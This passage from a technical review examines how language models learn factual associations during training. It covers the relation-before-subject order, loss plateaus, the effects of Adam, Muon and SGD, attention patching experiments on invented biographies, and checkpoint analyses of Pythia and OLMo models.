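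Other work suggests that this sensitivity is not just a quirk of the equations. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, studied a single memory matrix and facts of unequal frequency. They proved that idealised Adam learns all the facts about equally well with some orthogonal embeddings and very unevenly with others, while Muon learns them evenly with any orthogonal embeddings. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, tested copies of transformers that computed exactly the same function but had rotated query and key weights. The copies stayed equivalent under gradient descent but diverged at the first step under Adam. By the end of training with Adam, the products of their query and key matrices differed by 56%. In *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024), Adam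 trained a GPT-2 model with 125 million parameters significantly worse after a random rotation of the parameter space.

A real model learns its embeddings, which are neither one-hot nor Hadamard. The theory therefore makes no single prediction about the learning order under Adam, which only experiments can determine.

### Tests with SGD, Adam and Muon

Li and colleagues trained the one-layer model with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and with practical versions of Muon and Adam. The learning-time ratio stayed close to 1 under Muon, as predicted. Learning slowed down sharply under SGD when the accuracy target became strict, but not under Muon or Adam.

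They then trained a Pythia language model with 35 million parameters on questions and answers about 8,192 fictional people. Each person had six attributes, for a total of 49,152 facts, and each attribute had four question templates for training and two for evaluation. They tracked how often the model's answer had the wrong relation and how often it had the wrong subject.

Under all three optimisers, the relation error was much smaller than the subject error, so nearly all mistakes were answers of the right type that belonged to someone else. With SGD, the subject error barely fell before step 10,000. It fell much earlier with Muon, and AdamW, a common variant of Adam, was between the two. After step 30,000, all three had similar accuracy.

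In this test, the optimiser changed how long the model took to learn the subjects, but it did not reverse the order or give a lasting advantage. A delay under Muon is not surprising with so many people and so few attributes. The formula for idealised Muon gives a ratio of about 2.4 for 8,192 subjects and 6 relations, compared with about 40 for gradient flow. Li and colleagues used only one dataset size, so the test does not show how the delay grows with the number of people.

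Wang and colleagues trained a larger model, with 160 million parameters, on questions about more than 200,000 invented people, some of whom appeared far more often than others. The model quickly learned the facts about the most frequent people whether it was trained with Muon, Adam or SGD. For rare people, it did best with Muon and worst with SGD.

They also trained the model on web text, applying Muon to some of its matrices and Adam to the rest.

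| Matrices trained with Muon | Validation loss after 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| None | 3.92 |
| Query and key | 3.89 |
| Value, output and feed-forward | 3.59 |
| All of these | 3.57 |

Almost all of the gain came from the matrices that researchers interpret as associative memories. This fits the toy model, where Muon can equalise the singular values of the memory matrix but has none to equalise in the key-query matrix.

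### Random batches

The equations use the gradient averaged over all possible sequences, while real training estimates it from small random batches. The noise in these estimates doesn't change the average update for SGD, but it does for Muon. Jacobs and Burkholz (2026) showed in *From Parallel to Sequential* that this noise can restore the learning order under Muon.

Suppose the true gradient is 0.1 in a subject direction and 0.2 in a relation direction, and Muon keeps only the sign in each direction. Without noise, both would move by 1. If each batch adds noise with a standard deviation of 1, Muon steps the right way 54% of the time for the subject and 58% for the relation. The average movement is then 0.08 for the subject and 0.16 for the relation, so the relation again moves twice as far.

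Jacobs and Burkholz derived this effect for linear networks and did not study facts. In a language model with 162 million parameters, smaller batches led to weight matrices that used fewer directions, as they expected, but quadrupling the batch size changed their measure of this by only 0.6%. The noise also did not restore the order in Li and colleagues' one-layer runs, where the ratio under Muon stayed near 1 with batches of 128. The noise probably matters more when there are thousands of subjects, because most of them are missing from any one batch.

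### Overlapping embeddings and limited data

Orthogonal embeddings simplify the analysis but limit how many associations a matrix can store. Nichani and colleagues showed that a d-by-d matrix can store only d associations with one-hot embeddings, but d² with random embeddings, up to logarithmic factors. Random embeddings overlap, and the resulting interference makes training harder to analyse.

Vural and colleagues studied this case with a limited number N of training sequences. In their task, each sequence contains L random tokens from a vocabulary of V, one of which is marked. The model has to find the marked token and output its answer. It uses softmax attention and random embeddings with fewer than V dimensions. They analyse three gradient steps, a small one followed by two large ones.

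Learning succeeds if the attention head can pick out the marked token despite the noise from overlapping embeddings and limited data. For a model without a feed-forward layer, this requires, up to logarithmic factors,

$$d^2 \gtrsim \max\left\{V,\; \frac{V^{2/3} L^{8/3}}{N^{4/3}}\right\}.$$

The first term is the number of weights needed to store V associations. The second is the number needed to learn them from the available data, and it grows quickly with sequence length.

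| Sequence length L | Training sequences N | Weights needed, d² | Increase when V doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| $V^{0.5}$ | $V \log V$ | $V$ | 2 times |
| $V$ | $V \log V$ | $V^2$ | 4 times |
| $V$ | $V^{1.5}$ | $V^{1.33}$ | 2.5 times |

In the second row, d has to grow as fast as V, so the model gains nothing from letting its embeddings overlap. More data restores much of that benefit. The measured exponents, 2.02 for the second row and 1.42 for the third, agreed fairly well with the theory. When Vural and colleagues trained the model with Adam for 16 passes through the data, the requirement in the second row came close to the minimum of V. Much of the excess over that minimum therefore arises early in training.

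These results show how much data and how many weights a model needs for recall under more realistic conditions. They cannot show whether a model learns relations before subjects, because the task has only one informative token. For overlapping embeddings, the evidence on learning order comes from two experiments, the small softmax run by Nichani and colleagues and the Pythia test.

Kim and colleagues compared Muon and SGD on a single memory matrix with overlapping embeddings. Muon stored far more facts than SGD in the first step, but only with large batches. With small batches, both stored about the same number, since neither can learn facts missing from the batch. Later in training, both approached maximum capacity at a similar speed. This early, fading advantage also matches the Pythia curves.

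### Softmax attention and feed-forward layers

In linear attention, the head can give more weight to the relation token without taking any from the subject token. Softmax attention weights have a fixed total, so more weight on one token leaves less for the other, and the equations for the two no longer separate. A feed-forward layer can also treat "France" and "capital" together as a single key, so the probability of the right answer need not split into a subject part and a relation part.

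No theorem discussed here establishes the learning order for a model with softmax attention or trained feed-forward layers. Vural and colleagues included a feed-forward layer in one version of their model, but left its first matrix random and untrained. They found that a wider layer could make up for a smaller embedding dimension, though the model then needed more weights in total. The Pythia model has both softmax attention and trained feed-forward layers, and it still made far fewer relation errors than subject errors. The order can therefore hold in a model with both features, even though the equations used to derive it no longer apply.

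### What a model can lose by learning everything at once

A shorter plateau may have a drawback. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) argue in *To Use or not to Use Muon* that learning simple patterns first can help a model discover structure that different tasks share. They trained linear networks on a simple mapping with seven input formats and seven output formats, using only 14 of the 49 possible pairings. The networks trained with SGD and with a simplified Muon both learned these pairings perfectly, but only the SGD network also gave correct outputs for the other 35. The simplified Muon network had memorised each pairing separately, despite the noise from training on random batches.

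They found a similar failure in a two-layer softmax transformer that learned to count around a circle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. When trained with SGD, the model could also count in steps of −2, which were not in the training data, but when trained with Muon it did this poorly.

Learning the strongest pattern first does not always help. When a telltale pixel was added to images of handwritten digits, SGD relied on it less than Muon did if the pixel was faint, but Muon did better if the pixel was bright enough to become the strongest pattern.

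Li and colleagues consider their own results compatible with these, because factual recall benefits from a different kind of learning. If the answers are random, knowing the capital of Japan does not help a model recall the capital of France, so it loses little by learning each fact separately. Real facts often have more structure, such as the link between a person's birthplace and native language. For such facts, Muon could speed up recall of the training data while making it harder for the model to infer unseen facts.

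## Do language models trained on invented biographies show the same plateau?

If the toy models are right, a language model trained on biographies should first learn which values fit each attribute, then stall before it learns which value belongs to which person. Zucchet and colleagues tested this on an ordinary 8-layer transformer with softmax attention, trained feed-forward layers and 44 million non-embedding parameters. They trained it with AdamW on populations of 4,000 to 256,000 people, all equally likely to appear. In a run of the default length, each person appears on average about 512 times in the smallest population and 8 times in the largest.

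### Three phases of learning

The attribute loss, averaged over five runs with different random seeds, went through three phases. In the first, very short phase, the model learned how often each value occurs for each type of attribute. A model that gave all 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary the same probability would have a loss of 10.4 nats per token. By the end of this phase, the loss had dropped to the no-knowledge baseline of 6.78 nats for a whole attribute.

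In the second phase, the loss stayed at that baseline. Accuracy, which counted an answer as correct only if every token was right, was near zero. Both results would be expected if the model predicted from the relation alone, because giving everyone the same birthplace, university and so on would be right only about 0.3% of the time. In the third phase, the loss fell below the baseline and accuracy rose gradually as the model learned to link people to their attributes.

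A flat loss at the baseline is indirect evidence that the model ignores the name. Wang, Shang and colleagues (2026) examined the model's outputs in *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models*. They trained a 160-million-parameter Pythia model on biographies of 100,000 invented people and also found a plateau, however many biographies they wrote for each person. They then compared how a checkpoint from the plateau and one from the end of training completed the same test sentences. For each template, they measured how much individual responses differed from the overall distribution of answers. The responses differed less on the plateau than at the end of training, so on the plateau the model relied mainly on the template and made little use of the name.

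### What changes the length of the plateau

In the experiments of Zucchet and colleagues, the number of steps in the plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people. The average person had therefore appeared about the same number of times when the plateau ended and the model began to learn individual facts, whatever the size of the population.

They also varied the training method and the model.

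| Setting | Values tested |
|---|---|
| Peak learning rate | 0.0001 to 0.0016 |
| Weight decay (how strongly training shrinks the weights) | 0.01 to 1 |
| Batch size | 32 to 512 biographies |
| Parameters | 44, 163 and 400 million |
| How information moves between positions | Attention, or a recurrent network called Hawk |

All three phases appeared across these settings, and the length of the plateau depended more on the data than on model size. Most of these checks used a single random seed, because the five seeds in the main experiment had given very similar results.

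The recurrent network is the most informative of these checks because it has no attention. Instead, it carries information forward in a state that it updates at every token. It also goes through a plateau, so attention is not necessary to cause one.

### How errors reach the name

Zucchet and colleagues propose that the plateau lasts until the model has built a circuit, a set of components that together perform one task. Earlier studies of trained language models suggest that factual recall takes three steps. The steps for the sentence "James Frida Zhu is a native of Shanghai" would be as follows.

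1. The first attention layer gathers "James" and "Frida" at the position of "Zhu", so that one vector represents the full name.
2. The feed-forward layers use this vector as a key and add what they have stored about the person, such as the birthplace and the employer, at the same position.
3. At "of", where the model has to predict "Shanghai", a late attention layer reads from the position of "Zhu" and extracts the birthplace, because "native of" asks for one.

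The first step matters because no single part of the name identifies the person. First and middle names come from a list of 900, and last names come from a list of 1,000. Among 64,000 people, about 71 have the first name James and 64 have the last name Zhu.

During training, corrections travel along the same path in reverse. Suppose the model predicts Cairo instead of Shanghai. Backpropagation, the algorithm that calculates how each weight contributed to the error, passes a correction from "of" to the earlier positions that the late attention layer read from. Positions that received more attention get stronger corrections. Once this layer attends to "Zhu", the correction reaches the weights that look up this person. Before then, most of it goes to irrelevant words, and the model learns very little about James Frida Zhu from the sentence.

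The same argument could apply to a recurrent network, which has to learn to keep the name in its state until the answer comes. The argument also doesn't depend on feed-forward layers storing the facts. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* describes an 8-layer transformer without feed-forward layers that still learned to recall every fact in a similar set of biographies. In that model, the attention layers must look up the facts, but the corrections still have to reach the name.

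### Attention patching

If the missing circuit causes the plateau, a model that has the right attention patterns from the start should not plateau. Zucchet and colleagues tested this with a method they call attention patching. They first trained a reference model and saved checkpoints at various stages. They then trained a second model from the same initial weights, using one of the checkpoints to supply its attention patterns.

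Both models process the same biography. In each layer, the checkpoint calculates how much every position should read from every earlier one, and the second model uses these proportions instead of its own. The checkpoint does not change during this training. The second model still has to learn what information to pass along and all the facts about the people.

The second model had no plateau when it used attention patterns taken from the reference model after its plateau. Patterns from later in the reference model's training generally helped more. Most of this improvement came from changes during the reference model's plateau, so its attention was developing while its loss stayed flat.

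The patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 were an exception. They made learning slower than the patterns of an untrained model did.

Zucchet and colleagues also trained a model normally for a while and then froze its attention patterns, and they varied when the patching started independently of the checkpoint's age. These versions led to the same conclusions.

The experiment is stronger evidence than a correlation because it changes the attention and observes the effect. But it does not include the reverse test, in which a model starts with trained feed-forward layers and has to learn its attention. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, ran both tests on a different task. They trained a one-layer transformer to add neighbouring numbers in a sequence, modulo 17, which also produced a plateau. The plateau disappeared when they fixed the embeddings and attention weights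 at their final values and retrained the rest, but it remained when they fixed the feed-forward layer or the embeddings instead.

Multiplying the attention to the correct positions by 10 from the start sped up learning, while multiplying it by 0.5 or 0.2 made the plateau much longer. This agrees with the attention patching results and suggests that attention is a common bottleneck. However, this task has only 256 possible pairs of numbers to learn, so a trained feed-forward layer saves little work. It might save much more in a model that has to memorise 64,000 people.

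### Where the model attends during the plateau

Attention patching shows that the attention patterns improve, but not how they change. Zucchet and colleagues therefore measured two parts of the proposed circuit on 512 sequences. For the extraction step, they measured how much the model attends to the name and to the rest of the text when it predicts the first token of an attribute. They left out later tokens because a model can often complete a value such as "New York" from its first word. For the gathering step, they measured how much the last token of the name attends to the other name tokens in the first layer.

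Attention to the name was very low in the first phase, when the model was learning which values fit each attribute, then rose throughout the plateau. This probably explains why the patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 were so bad. An untrained model spreads its attention almost evenly, so the name gets at least a small share. By step 500, the model had shifted its attention towards words such as "native", which indicate that the answer is a city.

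The toy equations contain no such conflict, because tokens do not compete for attention when attention is linear. In the language model, which uses softmax attention, learning the relation first seems to have made the subject harder to learn. This competition can lengthen a plateau, but plateaus can occur without it, since Gopalani and Hu found one in a model with linear attention.

The model learned the gathering step within a few hundred training steps, so this step did not cause the plateau. Zucchet and colleagues suspect that the model learned it early because, in their data, the full name helps to predict the wording of the next sentence. Presumably it helps because each person's training biographies use only 20 of the 25 templates for each attribute. In ordinary text, a model might learn to gather names later, which could prolong the plateau.

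The paper points out three limits of these measurements. High attention to a token has no effect if the information passed on from that token is zero. The measurements are correlational. They also assume a simplified picture of how the model recalls facts, which leaves out the step that carries the attribute type to the position where the model predicts the answer.

### Does the growth match the toy model?

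The near-linear growth of the plateau matches the toy model's prediction under gradient flow, where the time to learn the subjects is also nearly proportional to their number. But gradient flow is an idealised version of SGD, and the language model was trained with AdamW. Li and colleagues also derived learning times for idealised versions of Adam and Muon, and these grow much more slowly. The table shows what each formula predicts if the number of subjects rises 64-fold, for example from 4,000 to 256,000, while the number of relations stays the same.

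| Idealised optimiser | Embeddings | Change in subject learning time, ignoring logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient flow | Any orthogonal | 64 times as long |
| Muon | Any orthogonal | 2.8 times as long |
| Adam | One-hot answers | No change |
| Adam | Hadamard subjects and answers | 2.8 times as long |
| Adam | One-hot subjects, Hadamard answers | About a third as long |

The plateau under AdamW therefore grew as the toy model predicts for gradient flow, and much faster than it predicts for idealised Adam with any of these embeddings.

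Random batches may account for the mismatch. In idealised Adam, every person affects every step. In the real runs with 64,000 people and batches of 128, each person appears only about once in 500 steps. With the settings used here, Adam's running estimate of a gradient's size mostly reflects roughly the last 20 steps, so it cannot even out signals that arrive hundreds of steps apart. If a person's facts move the weights only when that person appears, halving how often they appear should roughly double the time needed, which would restore the linear growth. This is an informal argument, not a result about AdamW.

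The comparison is loose for two other reasons. The formulas assume that every new subject brings a new answer for each relation, but the lists of cities and companies stay the same however many people there are. In the formulas, time is also the sum of the learning rate over all steps. The learning rate falls during the language model runs, so a late step counts for less than an early one.

### What causes the plateau?

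Zucchet and colleagues consider two explanations for the plateau besides the missing circuit. The weights may be near a saddle point, as in the toy model, or the model may have seen too few biographies of each person to detect that the attributes are fixed for that person rather than random. They take the plateau's near-linear growth with the number of people as support for the second explanation, because it means the plateau ends after a roughly fixed number of biographies per person.

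But this growth is consistent with both explanations. Gradient flow, which uses the exact gradient, also gives a nearly linear delay, so a plateau can grow with the population even when examples are not scarce.

Attention patching separates the explanations better. The second model starts without any stored facts and sees each person no more often than the reference model did, yet it has no plateau when given post-plateau attention patterns. A few biographies per person are evidently enough to start storing facts, provided that the model attends to the right tokens. A shortage of examples could still delay learning where to attend, because attending to the name only improves predictions if the same person's facts come up again, which takes longer in a larger population.

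In the Pythia test by Li and colleagues, subject errors fell later with SGD than with Muon even though both runs used the same data, so the number of examples cannot explain this difference either.

Wang and colleagues offer another explanation, similar to the toy model. Template tokens are more frequent than name tokens, so the model first learns what the template tokens predict and then relies on them. This explains the order of learning, but not why the plateau lengthens as the population grows. Zucchet and colleagues used the same lists of names for every population, so "James" and "Zhu" are as common among 256,000 people as among 4,000. Only the full names become rarer. The plateau's length must therefore depend on how often each person appears in training, not just on how often each token does.

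The saddle point and the missing circuit are compatible, and may even be two descriptions of the same thing. *The emergence of sparse attention*, a later paper led by Zucchet, shows this in a small model that has to learn which of T tokens to read and what to do with it. The relevant token is a vector of d numbers. Let w measure how much the model has learned about the mapping from this token to the answer, and let a be the relevant token's attention score minus that of the other tokens. Both start at zero, and at first they follow

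$$\frac{dw}{dt} \approx \frac{1 + a}{T\sqrt{d}}, \qquad \frac{da}{dt} \approx \frac{w}{T\sqrt{d}} .$$

At first only w grows, and slowly, because the relevant token starts with only 1/T of the attention. Then w and a speed up each other's growth, like the memory and attention weights in the toy model. The time to leave the plateau is roughly proportional to $T\sqrt{d}$, up to a logarithmic factor. The weights start in a nearly flat region, so the circuit is missing at first, and the loss stays flat as a result.

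The evidence thus favours slow learning of attention, slowed further by rare names, as the immediate cause of the plateau in the transformer. One remaining doubt about attention patching is that a checkpoint from after the plateau has already learned facts about the people, so its attention patterns may differ slightly from person to person and give the second model information about the answers. This is unlikely to explain the whole effect of patching, because Zucchet and colleagues also found that training on a small group first can help a model learn more about the whole population in the same number of steps. Some of what a model learns during the plateau must therefore carry over to people it has not yet seen.

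## Does real pretraining follow the same order?

In the biographies that Zucchet and colleagues used, every person appears equally often and each attribute is expressed with a small set of templates. Ordinary training text is much less regular. If the toy models also apply to ordinary text, a language model should first shift probability to answers of the right type, such as capitals, and then to the right answer. The second shift should happen earlier for common subjects than for rare ones.

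### What a direct test would measure

The developers of a few open models, including Pythia and OLMo, have published checkpoints from throughout training. To test the prediction, a researcher could give each checkpoint a prompt such as "The capital of Japan is the city of" and record the probability p of every possible continuation. Let $A_r$ be the list of all answers that fit relation r, and let a be the right one. Two numbers then describe the model's progress on the fact:

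$$P_{\text{type}} = \sum_{a' \in A_r} p(a'), \qquad P_{\text{right}} = \frac{p(a)}{P_{\text{type}}} .$$

The loss on the right answer is $-\log P_{\text{type}} - \log P_{\text{right}}$, much like the split Li and colleagues derived for the one-head model. If real pretraining follows the toy models, $P_{\text{type}}$ should rise first.

Suppose a checkpoint gives all capitals together a probability of 60% and Tokyo 1.2%, so $P_{\text{right}}$ is 0.02. If Tokyo also makes up about 2% of the capitals in such training sentences, the model has learned much about the relation but nothing about Japan. A checkpoint that gives all capitals 10% and Tokyo 9% would contradict the prediction, because $P_{\text{right}}$ is already 0.9 while most of the probability is still on words that are not capitals. Another check is to replace Japan with Kenya in the prompt, which should hardly change the probabilities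 during the plateau.

Li and colleagues made a similar measurement for invented people by counting wrong relations and wrong subjects separately. This is harder with natural text because nobody has a complete list of acceptable answers, and words such as "the" can follow almost any prompt.

Many public checkpoints also come too late. According to *Learning to Read Out* (2026), each Pythia model has 154 checkpoints, 11 from the first 512 steps and then one every 1,000 steps. By contrast, TinyLlama's first intermediate checkpoint is from step 5,000, and SmolLM3's checkpoints are 40,000 steps (about 94 billion tokens) apart. The whole plateau of a common fact could fall between two checkpoints this far apart, though perhaps not that of a rare one. The same problem affects *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026), which follows facts across tasks at intervals of about 14,000 steps.

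*Relation Before Entity* (Agarwal, 2026) found that information about the relation begins to control a model's output 10 to 16 layers before information about the subject does. This is the order of steps within a single pass through a trained model, and the model could have learned those steps in either order.

### Predictions follow longer contexts over time

Before researchers studied how language models learn facts, they had found a more general order in what the models learn. An n-gram is a sequence of n words or tokens. An n-gram model predicts the next word or token by counting what followed the previous n − 1 in the training text, so a bigram model uses one word of context and a trigram model uses two.

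Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, trained a transformer with 160 million parameters on 480 million tokens of simple children's stories. At each stage of training, he looked for the n-gram rule that came closest to each of the model's predictions. Some rules skipped a token or allowed any token in its place. Early in training, the predictions moved closer to rules of every length. Later they moved away from rules with up to four tokens of context but kept moving closer to those with six or seven. After training, the model's top prediction on new stories matched that of the best rule with up to seven tokens of context 78% of the time.

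*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) found the same progression in more than 1,400 checkpoints. The models ranged from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and two of the architectures were not transformers. The models' predictions correlated most strongly with single-word frequencies at first, then with bigrams, and so on up to 5-grams.

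This could produce the order that the toy models predict, but for a different reason. In "James Frida Zhu is a native of Shanghai", the two words before the answer are enough to indicate a city. An n-gram model needs five words of context to include "Zhu" and seven for the full name. A model that gradually uses longer contexts would therefore learn the relation first.

The two explanations make different predictions for "The capital of Japan is Tokyo", where "Japan" is two words before the answer and "capital" is four words before it. If context length sets the order, the model should learn what usually follows "Japan is" before it learns that the answer should be a capital. Distance from the answer plays no part in the toy task, so if real pretraining follows the toy task's order, the model should still learn the relation first. Comparing sentences where the subject is closer to the answer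 with sentences where the relation is closer, across training checkpoints, would help distinguish the two explanations.

The n-gram results do not settle this. The stories in Nguyen's study contain few facts about the world, and Michaelov and colleagues left out every sentence with a capitalised word anywhere but at the start, which removed most sentences that name people or places.

### Tokyo in a small Pythia model

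In *LensLapse* (2026), Okada, Sakai and Watanabe followed single facts through training with a tool that displays a model's predictions at successive checkpoints. One of their examples is the Tokyo prompt in a Pythia model with 70 million parameters.

| Training step | Prediction after "The capital of Japan is the city of" |
|---|---|
| 16 | Nearly uniform over all tokens |
| Up to about 1,000 | Probability of "Tokyo" near zero |
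| 8,000 | "Tokyo" ranks first for the first time |
| 12,000 to 56,000 | "Tokyo" is mostly not first, and falls to 3.0% at step 32,000 |
| 143,000 (end) | "Tokyo" at 8.2% |

The probability of "the" peaked in the middle of training and then declined. "Tokyo" ranked first at only 10 of the 38 checkpoints.

The model therefore learned a common word before the specific answer, which fits the prediction. But "the" is not a city, and Okada and colleagues do not report the total probability of all cities. Even at the end of training, almost 92% of the probability was on tokens other than "Tokyo". If most of that was on other cities, the model was still close to a relation-only prediction, but if most was on words such as "the", it had not fully learned the relation. The tool shows the ten most likely tokens at every checkpoint, so roughly checking which is true would take little work.

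The losses are also a complication, because the toy models keep a fact once they have learned it. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) measures such gains and losses using facts that the researchers added to the training data.

### Places and names in OLMo-7B

*Time Course MechInterp* (Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) tested 160 facts in OLMo-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. It examined the final model and 40 snapshots from training, one every 5,000 steps from step 5,000 (20 billion tokens) to step 200,000 (838 billion tokens). The facts covered ten relations. Seven were mainly about places, such as capitals and company headquarters, and the answers to the other three were the names of authors, chief executives and film directors.

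Hakimi and colleagues recorded whether the first token of the right answer was the model's top prediction (top-1 accuracy) and whether it was among the ten most likely (top-10 accuracy). Top-1 accuracy reached 80% by step 25,000 for places but only by step 70,000 for names. Top-10 accuracy for names was much higher than top-1 accuracy from about step 65,000. They conclude that the model first finds a pool of relevant candidates that includes the right name, and then learns to rank them.

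This resembles the toy models' prediction but tests it only weakly. An answer that ranks first is also in the top ten, so top-10 accuracy can never reach a given level later than top-1 accuracy. Top-10 accuracy also doesn't depend on what the other nine candidates are. If the model had learned about Japan before capitals, its top ten might contain "Tokyo" alongside "Japanese" and "yen", and it would get the same score.

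Top-10 accuracy reveals less when there are few possible answers. For official languages, it was already 100% at the first snapshot, while top-1 accuracy reached 100% at step 20,000. A few languages are official in many countries, so a model could often have the right one among its top ten answers without using the country. This result fits a relation-only stage well.

If the model ignored the film or book, its top ten guesses for the director or author would rarely include the right name, even though only the first token has to match. High top-10 accuracy on names therefore suggests that the model was already using the subject. The period when the right name was in the top ten but not yet first probably came after the plateau, when the model partly knew individual facts.

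The choice of facts also affects the curves. Hakimi and colleagues kept only facts for which the final model gave the right first token a probability above 75%, so the test leaves out everything the model never learned or later forgot. Many prompts also state the answer type, with endings such as "in the city of". The difference between places and names may have little to do with answer type, because the place entities appear about 46 times as often in the text the researchers searched.

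### Which parts of OLMo-7B take part

Hakimi and colleagues also traced which attention heads and feed-forward layers contributed to each token. Their method works backwards from the output and keeps only connections whose contribution exceeds a threshold. They called a head "general" if it contributed across whole sentences, "relation-answer" if it contributed mainly to answers for one relation, and "answer-specific" if it contributed mainly to the answer for one fact.

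| Attention heads (of 1,024) | Early in training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| General | 94 | 233 |
| Relation-answer | 8 | 78 |
| Answer-specific | 11 | 99 |
| All active heads, including a small fourth group | 113 | 423 |

General heads dominated at first, but the more specialised heads increased faster. The set of answer-specific heads changed most. Even between the last two checkpoints compared, its overlap was only 0.2, where 1 means identical sets.

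The groups of relation-answer heads and answer-specific heads were both small at the start and then grew about ninefold. The relation-answer heads should have appeared first if the model had built mechanisms for relations before those for individual facts. However, the labels are based on where a head contributes, not on what it has stored. The first snapshot may also be too late to show the order, because accuracy on some place relations was already high.

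The feed-forward layers seemed more stable. Most were general at first, and many changed to the relation-answer role between steps 35,000 and 40,000, when accuracy passed 80%. Some of this stability may come from the method. Hakimi and colleagues treated each feed-forward layer as a single unit, although it contains thousands of neurons, and used a threshold of 0.9 for these layers but 0.1 for attention heads.

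### Why an average can hide the plateau

The training loss of a real model usually falls smoothly, without a long plateau. This is consistent with the toy models, because many plateaus that end at different times can add up to a smooth curve.

Suppose a model is trained on 1,000 facts about birthplaces, each with 800 possible cities. The loss on a fact stays at 6.68 nats until the model learns it and then drops to zero. The second most common fact appears half as often as the most common one, the third a third as often, and so on. If the time to learn a fact is inversely proportional to its frequency, the model learns the most common fact at time 1, the tenth at time 10 and the last at time 1,000.

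| Time | Facts learned | Average loss, all facts weighted equally | Average loss, weighted by frequency in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6.68 | 6.68 |
| 1 | 1 | 6.67 | 5.79 |
| 10 | 10 | 6.61 | 4.07 |
| 100 | 100 | 6.01 | 2.05 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

The loss on each fact plateaus and then drops suddenly, but this pattern doesn't show in the average loss, whether facts are weighted equally or by frequency. The equally weighted average falls in a straight line over time. The frequency-weighted average, which is closer to the loss reported during training, falls quickly at first and then more and more slowly. The biography experiments avoid this problem because every person appears equally often.

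To find the plateau in real data, researchers would have to track each fact separately or align their learning curves at the point where the probability of the right answer starts to rise. Grouping facts by frequency would also help, since *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that frequency strongly predicts recall at OLMo checkpoints.

Averages hide other changes too. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026), Apertus models had steady scores on ten common datasets throughout pretraining, but on special tests they switched back and forth between following memorised patterns and following patterns in the prompt. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) points out that during fine-tuning, two models can reach similar accuracy with different mixtures of early learning, late learning and forgetting.

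### Splitting benchmarks into groups

Su, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves During Pretraining?*, found differences between groups of benchmark questions that were not visible in the overall scores. They took eight models with 4 billion parameters, each trained on web pages collected in a different year from 2017 to 2024, and calculated how much the loss on each question and its right answer varied between these models, relative to the average loss. They used this temporal variability score to divide 16,239 questions from six benchmarks into groups, and followed the groups through the training of six other models.

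At the earliest checkpoints, models answered high- and low-variability questions with similar accuracy. By the end of training, they were more accurate on the high-variability questions in 34 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark. The average gap was 7.3 points on a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 100. Adjusting for average loss reduced the gap to 3.7 points, and further adjustments for difficulty reduced it to 1.4 points.

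These results are consistent with a model learning different facts at different times, but they do not show whether it learns the type of answer first. The benchmarks are multiple-choice, and the wrong options are often the same type as the right one. In those cases, learning only the type would not raise a model's score above chance.

### The order of whole skills

In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared the order in which models learn whole tasks. They tested models from four families, ranging from 410 million to 13 billion parameters, on 91 tasks at about 20 checkpoints per model. Of these tasks, 53 were simple, such as copying a string or turning "run" into "running", and 38 combined simple tasks, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". They counted a task as learned at the first checkpoint where the model's accuracy passed 80%.

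All the models learned the tasks in a similar order. Copying came early, followed by changes of case and word form, then translation and other tasks that need knowledge. The rank correlation between two models' orders, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.81 over 45 pairs. The average fell to 0.50 when a task instead counted as learned once a model reached 80% of its own best accuracy, so the agreement depends heavily on the definition of learning. Models usually learned combined tasks no earlier than their parts, but 22 of 76 comparisons were exceptions.

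The findings are compatible with the toy models, but they concern the order in which models learn different tasks, not the stages of learning a single fact. Only two of the simple tasks, naming a country's capital and naming its currency, tested knowledge of the world. Both required an exact match, so answering "Paris" for the capital of Japan was scored the same as answering "the". Rescoring the same outputs to count wrong capitals separately from words that are not capitals would partly test the prediction.

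### From famous names to correct comparisons

Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison in Language Models*, studied how models answer questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. A model could choose the country it has seen more often, always choose the first or the last one mentioned, or compare the areas. At each checkpoint, the researchers fitted a regression that predicted the model's choices from these three factors. They then measured how much less accurate the regression was without each factor.

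They first trained models with 163 million parameters on natural text mixed with different amounts of synthetic comparison sentences.

| Share of comparison sentences | What the model relied on |
|---|---|
| 0% or 0.01% | Frequency, then position until the end of training |
| 0.1% | Frequency, then position, then the true values (from about step 2,500) |
| 1% | Frequency, then the true values (within the first 1,000 steps) |

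Reliance on frequency peaked at step 200 in every case. When the researchers selected text that mentioned all countries about equally often, the models relied on frequency much less and learned the correct comparison sooner. This is stronger evidence about causes than checkpoint studies alone can give, because the researchers changed the data and observed the effect. But selecting different text also changes the topics it covers, which may account for part of the effect.

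Chan and colleagues then examined OLMo-2 models with 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters, trained on natural text without the synthetic sentences. These models also relied first on frequency, then on position. The 13B model began to rely on the true values after about 1 trillion tokens, and the 32B model after about 400 billion. At the 32B model's first checkpoint, frequency was the main influence in 15 of 18 versions of the task, including 8 of the 9 that asked for the smaller value, where the more frequent name is usually the wrong choice.

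So the models used a general statistic before they used knowledge of particular countries, as the toy models would suggest. But the study cannot show whether they learned the type of answer first, because the question already includes two candidates of the right type. The toy models also have no equivalent of the position stage.

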